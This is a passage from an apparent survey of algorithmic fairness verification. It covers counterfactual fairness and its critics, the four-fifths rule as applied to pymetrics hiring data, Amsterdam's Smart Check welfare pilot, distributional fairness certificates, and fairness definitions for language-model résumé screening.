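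### What a verifier can prove once the model is fixed

If everyone accepts a causal model, counterfactual fairness becomes an ordinary mathematical claim. Suppose the score is 160 + cA + U and the predictor outputs w·score + vA. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

output = 160w + wU + (wc + v)A,

so the predictor is fair exactly when v = −wc. With c = −5 and w = 1, this gives the adjustment of +5A from the earlier example. If the true effect of A is −7, the same predictor still favours one group by 2 points.

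For a neural network, a verifier can add the structural equations as extra layers in front of the network, then use the two-copy construction for dependency fairness, with the copies sharing U instead of the other features. If the equations are piecewise linear and the observed features determine U, the query has the same form and the same tools apply. If the features leave U uncertain, the verifier has to compare two probability distributions for every person, which is closer to the counting problems behind demographic parity. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) instead develops formal rules of logic for checking the definition.

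Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not influence, so such a predictor needs no verifier. To build one, the developer must delete both A and every variable it influences. In the law school models, that would leave no recorded features.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, bound the unfairness that remains after a method corrects an existing predictor. In their example, a student's ability is a hidden variable, and under their assumptions counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among students of equal ability. The method ranks each student against others with the same ability and sex, then assigns the average prediction for that rank across the sexes. With high probability, the remaining unfairness is at most proportional to (log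 n / n)^(1/3) for n students, so halving the bound takes somewhat more than eight times as many students.

The guarantee assumes a known formula that recovers ability from a student's features and sex. That formula depends on the causal model, so supplying it means choosing a model. In the coin example, the formula for the hidden variable is X under model 1 and X xor A under model 2.

### Allowing some causal paths

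Requiring the removal of every effect of a protected attribute may be too strict. In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to the competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. If sex influences the choice of department, and that choice influences admission, basic counterfactual fairness forbids the university to use the choice without first removing the influence of sex.

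Path-specific counterfactual fairness forbids only effects along paths that someone has judged unfair. In the action step, the analyst changes A and holds the features on acceptable paths at their actual values. Kusner and colleagues consider the path through department choice acceptable if applicants chose freely. A critic could argue that this path is unfair because schools and families had steered women away from some subjects. The hiring rule raises the same issue, since an employer may use experience only if the path from sex to experience counts as acceptable.

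The path-specific definition reduces to dependency fairness if every path through another feature is acceptable, because all the other features stay fixed and only the attribute changes. It is the same as the original definition if no such path is acceptable. It also allows positions between these two, but it requires an extra moral judgment and still depends on the causal model.

### Bounds when the answer is unknown

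An auditor can first check whether a fairness measure is identifiable, meaning that the data and an agreed causal graph determine its value. The graph shows which variables influence which, without giving the equations. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) describes a calculus for this check. If the measure isn't identifiable, the auditor can still compute the smallest and largest values that fit the data.

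*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) bounds counterfactual unfairness by sorting people into types according to the outcome they would get under each value of its causes. Suppose a school admits 90% of applicants with A = 0 and 80% of those with A = 1, and no hidden factor influences both A and admission. If the school would admit a share t of applicants whatever their group, it would admit 0.9 − t only with A = 0, 0.8 − t only with A = 1, and the remaining t − 0.7 never. No share can be negative, so t lies between 0.7 and 0.8. The share of applicants whose decision depends on their group is 1.7 − 2t, which is between 10% and 30%.

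These bounds prove that the school's decisions are unfair under the definition, even though nobody knows which applicants are affected. For "output X" in the coin example, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 100%. Bounds can be decisive or useless, depending on the data. Calculating them can also require enormous computation, because the number of types grows very quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible types.

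Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, instead sample from the models that fit the data. They also consider several causal graphs when more than one fits the data. On the COMPAS data, they found that changing race to African-American was associated with higher risk scores through a spurious effect, which runs through common causes such as birthplace, not through race itself. Changing age from young to old directly lowered the scores.

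### Sensitivity to hidden common causes

The law school models can also fail because a hidden factor, such as family income, affects both GPA and LSAT. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how much unfairness such a mistake could cause:

1. Fit a model in which the error terms for GPA and LSAT are independent, and train a fair predictor on those error terms.
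2. Assume instead that the two error terms have correlation p, and refit the model.
3. Use the second model to compute each student's GPA and LSAT with a different race.
4. Give these values to the predictor and record the average squared change in its output.
5. Repeat for other values of p.

An expert judges which correlations are plausible. On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation p moved away from zero, changed slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that errors in the model caused the first rise and numerical problems caused the second. They found a similar pattern in a survey of British health service staff, where three features could share hidden causes.

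In both tests, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without. But the study measured the fair predictor's unfairness by how much its outputs changed when race changed, and the ordinary predictors' unfairness by how far their outputs were from the fair predictor's. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that an imperfect causal model is better than none.

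The analysis also covers only one kind of mistake. Every model it includes adds an error term to a function of a variable's causes, so a student with unusually high grades for their group always keeps that advantage after a change of race. The analysis therefore excludes models that reverse ranks, such as De Lara's second one, whatever the value of p.

### Whether it is just demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness, despite its causal model, achieves little more than demographic parity. Half of their argument is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. If the hidden factors have the same distribution in both groups, and changing a person's group never changes the distribution of their output, then the two groups' outputs must have the same distribution.

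Conversely, any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair. The proof defines the hidden variable U as the predictor's output. Since the output has the same distribution in every group, U is independent of A, and a predictor that outputs U is counterfactually fair.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that naming a mathematical construction U doesn't make it a real cause. Silva's counterexample is a predictor that reports how many standard deviations a person is above their own group's average. Its outputs have the same distribution in both groups, but it is counterfactually fair only if each person would have exactly the same standing in the other group. No experiment can measure the correlation between the two standings. If it is 0.5, a person one standard deviation above average would on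 average have been only half a standard deviation above average in the other group.

Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, is right about the second half of the argument. The coin example also shows this, since "output X" satisfies demographic parity under both models but is counterfactually fair under only one. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity isn't enough when someone else has specified the causal model, and say that their theorem lets them build their own. The practical danger is that a developer who is free to choose the causal model can present any predictor with demographic parity as counterfactually fair, just as an employer free to choose the population model can sometimes make a hiring rule pass.

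*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of the Berkeley case without hidden common causes. Under that model, auditors can therefore treat evidence against parity as evidence against counterfactual fairness. A sampling tool such as VeriFair could supply that evidence with little computation, although passing the parity test would prove nothing about individuals.

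Even this implication can fail if the hidden factors differ between groups. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, emphasise that selection can cause such differences. The law school survey, for instance, covers only admitted students. If admission depended on both race and talent, the two could be related among these students even if they are unrelated in the general population.

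Fawkes and colleagues also describe an applicant who earns the same scores as others despite a disability that halves the time they can study. They object that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this applicant as average, even though earning those scores took exceptional ability. Silva replies that a fair predictor can combine a person's actual score with the score they would have had if their disability status were different. If the disability never raises a score, this applicant ranks at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same actual score.

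### Whether a model can change someone's race

Some critics doubt that "if this student had been of another race" describes a definite situation. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin held that there is "no causation without manipulation", and an experimenter cannot change a person's race. Kusner and colleagues answer that changing race in a model is shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible on its own. For example, researchers have randomised the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives.

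Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a different objection. A causal graph treats sex as a self-contained trait with separate effects on things like department choice, and assumes that an analyst can change one effect while holding the others fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. Removing them leaves a bodily feature without the social meaning that makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. They propose replacing diagrams of what a social group causes with diagrams of what makes it up.

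The experiments with names are a good answer to Holland and Rubin but only a partial answer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. Changing a name leaves the applicant's schooling and work history unchanged, so it is close to flipping the race attribute alone. The law school model requires the grades a student would have earned if they had grown up as a member of another race. To compute them, someone must decide which facts about the student's life belong to their race and which belong to U. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that no such division exists, the specification doesn't describe anything that could be true or false, which is a worse problem for the verifier than missing evidence.

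## Hiring and welfare systems in use: verdicts that change with the population measured

American employment regulators compare how often an employer selects people from each group, not how an applicant would have fared as a member of another race. Anyone with the records can calculate these selection rates, but the result depends on which applicants the auditor counts together. One vendor's hiring models met the American standard when researchers pooled every application, yet fell short of it for Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they could test. In Amsterdam, a welfare model met the city's fairness standard on one set of applicants and missed it on the next.

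### The four-fifths rule

The American standard comes from 1978 federal guidelines. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests that the procedure has an adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. The short hiring rule described earlier had to meet the same threshold.

A small pool of applicants can produce a low ratio by chance, so the standard also requires the gap to be statistically significant. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, check this with a z-test. Suppose that group g has n_g applicants and a selection rate of s_g, that h is the most selected group, and that p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. Then

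z = (s_g − s_h) / √( p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n_g + 1/n_h) ),

and the gap is significant if z is at least 1.96 in absolute size. When two groups have the same true rate, chance produces a value that large about one time in twenty.

For example, an employer selects 580 of 1,000 White applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants. The rates are 58.0% and 43.3%, a ratio of 0.75, but z is only 1.6, so the test finds no adverse impact. If the employer selects 130 of 300 Black applicants instead, the rates stay the same, but z reaches 4.5 and the employer fails. An employer can therefore pass simply because few members of a group applied.

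Failing doesn't prove illegal discrimination, but it can be enough to start an investigation. The outcome may then depend on whether a less discriminatory procedure would have served the employer's needs equally well.

### One vendor and 1,746 positions

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose models screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from people chosen at random from its database. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The researchers treat the others as rejected because positions drew an average of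 2,404 applications each, and recruiters could hardly have read them all.

Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, which passes. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar result. But American guidelines judge each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues found a different picture when they did the same:

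| Group | Recommended overall | Pooled ratio | Ratio across positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.839 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 0.870 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.916 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.962 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

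The two ratio columns differ because the second is probably an average over positions. White applicants had the highest rate overall, so their pooled ratio must be 1. Their 0.962 makes sense only if the calculation compares groups within each position, where another group occasionally had the highest rate. The exact formula is uncertain because weighting the study's figures for each occupation by the number of positions gives 0.843 for Black applicants instead of 0.839. Both numbers are above 0.8, so even the average over positions does not reveal the positions that fall below that threshold.

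The last column corrects for the number of tests. When a group's true rate equals that of a fixed comparison group, it will still appear significantly behind by chance in about one position in forty, or about 19 of 772. Requiring a ratio below 0.8 removes some of these false alarms. Comparing with whichever group had the highest observed rate adds others, because that rate can be high by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05k/m, and keeps only the first k findings. On average, no more than about 5% of the findings it keeps should be false.

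For Black applicants, the correction removes 54 positions from those showing adverse impact. A regulator who investigated only one of those 54 positions would run a single test and find adverse impact, so the verdict depends partly on how many other positions the auditor examines. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the uncorrected results may matter as much for enforcement.

The 82 remaining positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. That share is so large partly because a test detects a gap more easily in a large pool. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions as often as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

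These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove them from every model before use. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training. One possible explanation is that later applicants for a position differed from the people on whom the company had checked the model, but the study doesn't test this.

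### How pooling hides a disparity or creates one

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The first half of this table illustrates that case with invented numbers. In the second half, a tool treats the two groups identically within each job, but the groups apply for different jobs.

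| | Warehouse | Finance | Both jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite disparities: Black applicants | 320 of 400 (80%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Opposite disparities: White applicants | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Lower rate divided by higher | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Equal treatment: Black applicants | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
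| Equal treatment: White applicants | 240 of 300 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Lower rate divided by higher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The first tool satisfies demographic parity exactly in the pooled data but fails it in each job, against White applicants in one and Black applicants in the other. The second tool fails only in the pooled data, as Berkeley's graduate admissions did. Neither pooled nor per-job measurement is always stricter. For a vendor with 156 clients, though, the pooled figure doesn't describe any one employer's decisions, because no employer hires for all 1,746 positions.

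Hiring models can select fairly across groups in every position and still reject the same people repeatedly, which group selection rates don't show. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% received no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applicants on average, so if each decision were independent, only about 3% of people would be rejected all four times. The rate is higher because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models evaluate the same data. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would predict. Demographic parity does not limit repeated rejection, because it depends only on how many members of each group an employer selects, not on whether the same individuals are rejected each time.

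### What missing data on race leaves open

The study has no record of race for 60% of applicants, because some chose not to give it and some employers didn't let pymetrics ask. As a result, 974 of the 1,746 positions fell short of the minimum of 30 applicants with a recorded race and were left out of the test for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low for this reason, and they are probably right about the number of people affected.

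For any single position, however, the missing records could change the verdict in either direction. Suppose 200 Black applicants gave their race and the model recommended 45% of them, compared with 60% of White applicants. The ratio is 0.75, which fails. If another 300 Black applicants left the question blank and the model recommended 55% of those, the rate for all Black applicants is 51% and the ratio is 0.85, which passes.

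### Searching for the group that fares worst

Dividing applicants by position exposed disparities that the total had hidden, and dividing them by several protected attributes at once can do the same. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. In a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, a classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people, but no Black women.

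To rule this out, Kearns and colleagues require approximate parity for every group g in a large collection:

(share of the population in g) × |acceptance rate of g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ.

For Black women in the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while for each sex and each race alone it is zero. Because the first factor is the group's share of the population, the definition permits large gaps in very small groups, which no dataset could measure reliably. But with γ = 0.01 and an overall acceptance rate of 50%, a classifier could also reject every member of a group that makes up 2% of the population and still pass.

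The collection can't include every possible group, because an auditor could define the people a classifier misclassified as a group after the fact, and any imperfect classifier would then be unfair. So someone has to decide which attributes can define a group and how they may combine. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million groups if each group must specify all twenty, and about 3.5 billion if a group may leave some out.

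VeriFair's kind of sampling needed about 72,500 people to estimate one rate to within a percentage point. About 182,000 people are enough to estimate, for all 3.5 billion groups at once, the share of the population that belongs to the group and receives a positive decision, with the same accuracy and the same tiny chance of error. The difficulty is finding the worst group without checking them one by one.

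Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts better than chance when no rule is perfect. If a classifier accepts half of the people it evaluates but treats some group differently, a rule based only on protected attributes can predict its decisions better than a coin flip. In the example, predicting rejection for Black women and acceptance for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Conversely, any such rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a group whose acceptance rate is unusual. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always find such a rule in polynomial time, even when the rules are simple combinations of attributes.

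As with robustness, this hardness applies to the worst case. An auditor with only sex and five racial categories can check every combination in moments. For larger collections of groups, ordinary learning methods often find a violation if one exists. Kearns and colleagues used regression to search groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on crime in American communities, and trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across the groups they searched. Anyone can confirm a violation found this way by computing the group's rate, but a search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists.

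The problem also occurs outside invented classifiers. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making classifiers fair often equalised rates for each attribute alone but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes. The pymetrics study tested each race as a whole. On average, a position received roughly 90 applications from people who identified as Black, so dividing these applicants by sex and age would soon leave too few people for a significance test.

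### Amsterdam chooses a definition

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city of Amsterdam, raised the same objection to a model called Smart Check. He wrote that correcting its bias against migrants might leave it biased against migrant women, and that correcting that bias might leave it biased against migrant women in certain postcodes. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the statistics.

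Smart Check predicted which applications for welfare needed an investigation. It gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The features excluded sex, nationality and age. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and hoped it would send fewer people to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home.

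The city could measure fairness in several ways. These are the rates for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |

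The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the others, much as in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is easier to measure because the city only has to investigate the people the model flags, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people it doesn't flag deserved an investigation.

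But an equal false positive share doesn't give innocent applicants an equal risk. The rates in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this sample needed an investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, the false positive rate would be 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants, so an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still be about 30% more likely to face an investigation than an innocent Dutch applicant.

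### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions for comparison, which few organisations do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

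To correct the model, the city changed how much each past investigation counted in training. In the usual version of this technique, the weights remove any connection between group and outcome in the training data. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants needed an investigation. The 40 Western applicants who needed one and the 40 non-Western applicants who did not each get a weight of 1.25, and everyone else gets 0.83. After weighting, half of each group needs an investigation, so features that stand in for nationality become less useful for prediction.

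On the test data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flagged people who were innocent grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which overstates the theorems behind the COMPAS dispute. They rule out exact equality on several measures but don't prevent a better model from narrowing several gaps at once. In the city's Algorithm Register, the *Researchworthiness* entry written for the pilot stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

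In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time, it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model and the fairness definition were the same as in the earlier successful test, but the applicants were different.

The choice of threshold explains part of the failure. More than half of the cases in the training data needed an investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider population, so a threshold suited to the first group would flag far too many people in the second. Raising the threshold could have fixed that. The difference between the groups doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody has established the cause.

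Chance may have played a part. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women is 12.2%, which gives a z-test value of 1.4 and isn't significant. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap gives 2.1, which is just significant. Openresearch Amsterdam, the city's research site, therefore has reasonable grounds for calling the bias analysis of this small pilot inconclusive. The site also reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, with hardly any improvement in finding the right cases. It says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no direct comparison to show which method worked better.

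A larger sample would have helped, but it would have been expensive. As with the offer rates earlier, estimating a group's false positive share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 applicants, more than twenty times as many as the pilot had for each sex. VeriFair can simulate that many people in seconds because demographic parity depends only on the model's decisions. Amsterdam needed human investigators to determine whether each flagged person deserved to be flagged.

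In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty, and the city council later agreed. The month before, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city's executive had accepted that it should discuss with the city council how much certainty about bias to aim for. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers with biases of their own. This is a serious objection to demanding certainty from the model alone, but it doesn't answer the concern of a council of welfare recipients and advocates that had opposed the project from the start. In the Pulitzer Center article, they call it disproportionate to run every applicant through an algorithm when only about 3% of applications are fraudulent.

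### Certificates for populations that shift

Amsterdam's test result held for one set of applicants, but the city needed a guarantee that would also cover the next. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) try to provide one in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*. Their certificate is an upper limit on a model's average error for any population that is within a chosen distance ρ of the one in the data and has the same base rate in every group.

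They measure distance with the Hellinger distance H. For two populations that give the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ to the same categories,

H² = 1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

H is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. In the simpler version of the problem, only the sizes of the groups and the base rate can change. People with the same protected attribute s and the same true outcome y keep the same features, so the model's error rate for them, E_{s,y}, also stays the same. If group s makes up a share k_s of the new population and outcome y has the same probability r_y in every group, the certificate is the maximum of

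Σ k_s r_y E_{s,y}, subject to Σ √(p_{s,y} k_s r_y) ≥ 1 − ρ²,

where p_{s,y} is the share of people in the data with attribute s and outcome y. Ordinary software can solve this exactly. It needs only a few error rates, so a network with a billion parameters is no harder than a small one.

In the Broward County data for COMPAS, the nearest population in which Black and white defendants have equal rearrest rates is at a distance of about 0.04, so no certificate exists for a smaller radius. For ρ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 36.6%, compared with 34.9% in the actual data. This maximum occurs in a population that is roughly 69% Black with a rearrest rate of 38%. The certificate therefore shows only a slight increase in error, and it doesn't reveal the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. It bounds the average error over everyone, and a shift this small can't put much more weight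 on the people whom the tool treats worst.

Kang and colleagues prove that their approach implies demographic parity and equalized odds to within ε if the error is at most ε for each combination of group and outcome. In Broward County the largest of these error rates is 47.7%, so the guarantee allows gaps of up to 47.7 percentage points. The largest actual gap in error rates is 21 points. Since the error rates are fixed in this version of the problem, subtracting one from another gives a better answer than the certificate.

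The more general version also lets people's features change within each group. It requires an error measure with a known maximum and a limit on how much each group can change. Kang and colleagues tested both versions on small networks and six datasets, comparing each certificate with the model's performance on 30,000 generated populations. The bounds were close to the worst results for the simple version and looser for the general one.

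The requirement of equal base rates is the hardest to accept, because welfare applicants in Amsterdam may not meet it. In the sample behind the city's figures, the two rates were 47% and 60%. Kang and colleagues argue for the requirement because the usual definitions of fairness can all hold when base rates are equal, so any remaining unfairness comes from the model. The radius is just as uncertain. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants needed an investigation, that difference alone would put the two populations 0.36 apart, several times the radius in the COMPAS example.

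*From Fragile to Certified* bounds the worst-case unfairness itself, which is closer to what Amsterdam wanted, but the city would still have had the same problem of choosing a radius.

### What the law asks for

No American law in this area requires a certificate. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

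It also leaves the choice of population open, so the problem in the pymetrics data can recur. The city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its sample calculation appears to merge them, so a vendor could report a ratio of 0.90 while many of its clients' positions fail. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. They also cite research showing that employers often decide for themselves that they aren't covered, which has limited the law's effect.

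A 2024 Colorado law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state repealed that duty in May 2026, before it took effect. The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk, which brings compliance duties but no fixed fairness threshold.

At the federal level, the four-fifths rule rests on disparate impact, the principle that a procedure can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the consequences for employment law were still unclear. The order didn't repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind the rule, so applicants can still bring these claims to court themselves.

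## Language models that judge people: fairness definitions for text

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Workday, which makes screening software, to face a class action alleging that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

The pymetrics models scored numerical results from games. An employer can now give a résumé and a job advertisement to a language model and ask whether to interview the applicant. A language model is a network that takes a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The earlier definitions assume that each person is a row in a table and that the output is a decision or a score, but a language model may instead receive a text about the person and reply with more text.

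### What each definition loses

In census data, a verifier can flip a person's sex by changing a 0 to a 1, but a résumé has no such column. It may reveal sex or ethnicity through a name, a pronoun, a language or a student society, so an auditor has to write a second résumé and decide which of these to change. Many auditors change only the name. But Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name also signals education, income and citizenship. A new name can also suggest a different age, because first names go in and out of fashion. If the score changes, the auditor can't tell which signal caused it.

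Keita and colleagues changed several résumé cues at once, including pronouns and memberships, and then asked four models to identify the applicant's ethnic group. The models answered correctly at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for the White versions, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing a "Black" résumé with a "White" one may therefore mean comparing a résumé that states an ethnicity with one that doesn't.

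Demographic parity depends on the distribution of inputs, and here the input is the whole prompt, including the résumé, the job advertisement, the instructions and perhaps the other candidates. An employer with a fixed set of instructions can sample its own applicants, but the company that developed the model can't, because it doesn't know who will use the model or what they will ask. Equalized odds also requires knowing which applicants would have done the job well, and employers rarely learn this about the people they reject.

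Open-ended replies are also hard to compare. Two assessments of an applicant can differ in every sentence but give the same recommendation, while changing one word can reverse it. Individual fairness therefore requires a similarity metric for replies as well as one for people. Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how a person's sex or race influenced everything they wrote about themselves.

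### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that better data wouldn't solve these problems, and that no general-purpose language model can satisfy the formal definitions across all its uses. Their main arguments are:

- Nobody can remove protected attributes from the training text without damaging it. A story about Alice, who finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, makes little sense without Portugal. Models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from other clues.
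- Group fairness needs a target population, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. They cite a 2021 theorem that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population to which someone might apply it.
- No single similarity metric suits every task, and neither does a single causal model.
- Removing all information about an attribute from a model's internal representations would suit some tasks and ruin others. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know it.

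They also point out that fairness doesn't compose, meaning that two fair models can form an unfair system. Suppose two screening tools each recommend half of the men and half of the women, and an employer interviews only people whom both recommend. If the tools choose the same women but different men, half of the women and none of the men get an interview.

The population argument also applies to much simpler systems. The two-condition hiring rule passed for one pool of applicants and failed for another, but an employer could still check it against its own pool. An employer that uses one prompt to screen applicants for one post likewise has a population, a decision and a list of protected attributes. Anthis and colleagues accept this and recommend evaluating models in specific contexts. They also acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that new frameworks might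 overcome it. Their argument is convincing against a developer who wants to certify a model once for every use, but much weaker against an employer with one use. Resnik (2025) makes the broader claim that bias is unavoidable in current language models because it follows so directly from their design.

Some researchers have built systems around language models so that the usual group fairness definitions apply. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) prompts a closed model to predict both the outcome and the protected attribute, then trains a small classifier on those predictions with an ordinary fairness algorithm. The definitions apply to the small classifier because it makes the final decision. However, the closed model's predictions may leave out information that a fair and accurate decision requires.

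Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, address open-ended text. In their example, an analyst wants invented stories about job applicants of a given sex and age. Sex may influence salary through education, but not directly. Their method, CFG, works as follows:

1. Extract the relevant concepts from the request, here sex, age, education, employment and salary.
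2. Fit a population model to census data and obtain a causal diagram.
3. Remove the effects that the analyst has ruled out and keep the permitted ones.
4. Draw values from the adjusted model and have the language model write a story around them.

CFG has a formal guarantee when the analyst removes every discriminatory effect. The guarantee covers the adjusted population model, not the finished text. It also depends on causal assumptions that, as with the law school models, data can't fully confirm.

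### A certificate from 50 samples

Robustness verifiers can't check large language models. According to *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), these verifiers need access to the weights, which many companies keep secret, and their bounds become too loose on large networks. Randomized smoothing doesn't need the weights, but *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, objects that the method certifies a smoothed model, which takes orders of magnitude more computation to run than the original.

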